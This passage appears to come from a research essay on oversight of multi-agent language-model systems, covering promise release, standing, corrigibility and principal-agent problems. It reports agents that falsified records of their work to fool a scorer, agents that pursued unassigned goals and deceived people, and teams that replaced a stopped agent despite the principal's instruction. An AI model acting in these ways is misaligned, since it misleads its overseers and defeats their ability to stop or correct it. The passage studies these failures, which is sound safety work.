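Suppose the developer tells A to abandon the search feature after A has promised B a lookup function. On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, A cannot cancel the commitment alone. In later versions of the theory of Levesque and colleagues, however, the developer's change of mind removes the reason for the goal, so A only has to tell B about the change. A's promise then prevents A from dropping the function because A changed its own mind, but not from following their principal's new instruction.

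It is harder to know what A should do if a third agent says, "Don't bother with that function." Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call the power to release a promise *standing*. The people with standing are:

- the person to whom the agent made the promise;
- anyone that person has named to decide;
- anyone whom the operator's policy authorises.

Outranking someone does not by itself give a person the right to cancel a promise made to them. If an assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room, her manager cannot cancel the promise unless Alice or the policy has given the manager that power.

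Wei and colleagues tested six models in a simulated workplace chat. The assistant promised a staff member that it would do something once a condition was met, and in most versions someone later told it to cancel. The assistant could err by dropping the promise when that person had no right to cancel it, or by carrying it out after a valid cancellation.

The larger models tended to drop promises too readily. With no policy in their instructions, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of cases after an ordinary colleague cancelled it directly, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Smaller models more often ignored valid cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B still kept the promise in 69% of cases after the person it had made the promise to cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then carried out the promise a few messages later.

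The researchers then added a policy that only the requester, or someone the requester named, could cancel. They also gave five of the models a *ledger*, in which the assistant recorded each promise and whether it still stood:

| Model | Acted after a valid release, no policy | The same, with policy | Fully correct, no policy | Fully correct, with policy | Fully correct, with policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
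| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 67% | 62% | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| **Gemma-4-12B** | 53% | 43% | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 32% | 25% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 4% | 8% | 35% | 63% | 73% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 21% | 49% | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 0% | 0% | 50% | 81% | not tested |

The policy specified whose word counted, but it did not help the models track which promises had ended. The ledger did. Used without the policy, it cut the first error in the table to 6% or less in four of the five models. But it also preserved mistakes, and without the policy the models recorded a cancellation by someone without standing as valid in 42% to 85% of cases. When the researchers supplied a record that identified only the person to whom the assistant owed the promise, Gemma became more likely to carry out cancelled promises, because the record still listed them as open.

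Nearly all the models were also too willing to revive a cancelled promise. In these cases, the requester had cancelled, and then a colleague with no authority over the request said to go ahead. Without a policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed in 8%. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a *corrigible* agent, which accepts correction from its legitimate principals, from a *submissive* one, which follows anyone's instructions. An agent that drops or revives promises on any colleague's word is closer to submissive.

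The conversations were scripted, and the assistant made its promises to people, not to other agents. Still, the definition of standing suggests a rule for the developer, who is both operator and principal. She can tell A and B that any promise between them ends when she says so, and that neither can end it by claiming to speak for her. She also needs to limit what they may promise. The agent that promised its peers a risky test had no authority to offer help with cheating, so no one should have needed to release it.

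A team may disobey the principal even if each of its agents obeys her. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. This could happen if she tells A to stop and A complies, but B treats A's absence as a fault and finds a replacement, as a STEAM team would. To prevent this, she has to cancel the team's goal as well as A's part in it.

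### Conflicting goals or missing information

Economists call it a *principal-agent problem* when someone delegates work to an agent whose goals differ from hers and whose knowledge or actions she cannot fully observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that teams of language-model agents fit this description. In their account, a supervising agent can be a principal too. It sees its subagents' reports but not everything they read or did, and checking all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. They also cite experiments in which models pursued goals nobody had given them and deceived people. The resulting shortfall from what the principal wanted is called *agency loss*.

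On this view, remedies include better monitoring, or rewards that make it worthwhile for the agent to do what the principal wants. But rewards can be expensive. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, an employer cannot see whether a miner works hard. The miner finds either $500 or $2,000 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from 1/3 to 2/3. A wage of w dollars gives him √w units of utility, and the effort of working hard lowers his utility by 10. To make hard work worthwhile for him, the employer would have to offer a $900 bonus for the larger find. Rauba and colleagues calculate that $100 is enough, but by their own figures that bonus raises his expected utility from working hard by only (2/3 − 1/3) × √100, or about 3.3, which does not make up for the effort. With the $900 bonus, the employer would expect a profit of $900, less than the $1,000 she would expect if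 she paid nothing and he did not work hard.

Before designing rewards, the principal should therefore check whether the agents' goals conflict with hers. Rauba and colleagues accept that unequal information does no harm when agents report truthfully and their incentives align. But it may do harm even then. In the hidden-profile tasks, agents with a common goal chose badly because the decisive facts stayed scattered among them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes how agents can together exhaust a shared energy reserve even when each draws on it for a reasonable purpose.

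Honest agents can also be wrong together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that joint errors in a three-agent system for sorting cases were about 3.5 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently. In 57% of the errors, the agents agreed with one another. Rewarding them for honesty would not have corrected those errors.

The two main cases here call for different remedies. In the consultancy, single agents reasoned about ethics when they saw the whole problem, so a hidden goal is not needed to explain the teams' failures. A principal could write the constraint into every subtask and let an agent that sees the whole proposal veto it. The Hugging Face agents knew they were acting outside their instructions, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their work to fool the scorer. This is much closer to what economists call hidden action, and repeating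 the instructions probably would not have stopped it.
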